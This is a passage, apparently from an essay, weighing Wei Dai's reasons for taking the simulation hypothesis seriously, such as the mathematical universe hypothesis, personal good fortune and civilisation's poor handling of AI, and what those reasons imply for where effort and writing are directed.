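2. Simulators may have many motives besides interest in their ancestors. They might want to study aliens or superintelligent AIs, bargain with beings they can't contact, collect philosophical ideas, entertain themselves or do good.
3. Wei Dai has been personally fortunate in ways that seem likelier in a simulation.
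4. Our civilization is handling AI badly. It looks likelier than in 2010 that we will go through the transition to advanced AI blindly, with key decision makers ignoring important philosophical and strategic questions, and this makes it less worthwhile to try to influence base reality.

The first reason draws on an idea from Wei Dai's *Beyond Astronomical Waste*. If something like Max Tegmark's mathematical universe hypothesis is true, and every mathematically possible universe exists, then universes much richer than ours probably contain many simulations of it. This could change Tomasik's result, because the simulators would no longer depend on computing power from a future like ours. If they ran a million times as many simulations of us as his estimate implies, the far future's lead would fall from 10⁷ to 10. However, the hypothesis is extremely speculative. When a reader asked how anyone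 could reason about such universes, they were told that this was just a best guess.

Personal good fortune is evidence that only Wei Dai has, and using it to judge where one is seems to conflict with the 2010 advice not to assign probabilities to one's location. An updateless theorist could restate the argument as a policy. If most instances with such luck are in simulations, it may be best for lucky instances to pay more attention to simulators.

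The fourth reason can also support the opposite conclusion, because when few decision makers are paying attention, one more careful person may make an unusually large difference. Wei Dai's conclusion is right only if the neglect has made failure so likely that extra effort can seldom prevent it.

None of the four reasons favors malaria nets. Wei Dai hopes to influence whoever runs the simulations, which is the kind of influence Tomasik considered weak. The collection of philosophical ideas may be an exception, if simulators value thoughts that minds unlike their own arrive at independently. The practical change is small. Wei Dai now thinks and writes with possible simulators as an additional audience, hoping some will find the ideas useful even if most people here ignore them. An essay on AI safety can serve both audiences with little extra work.
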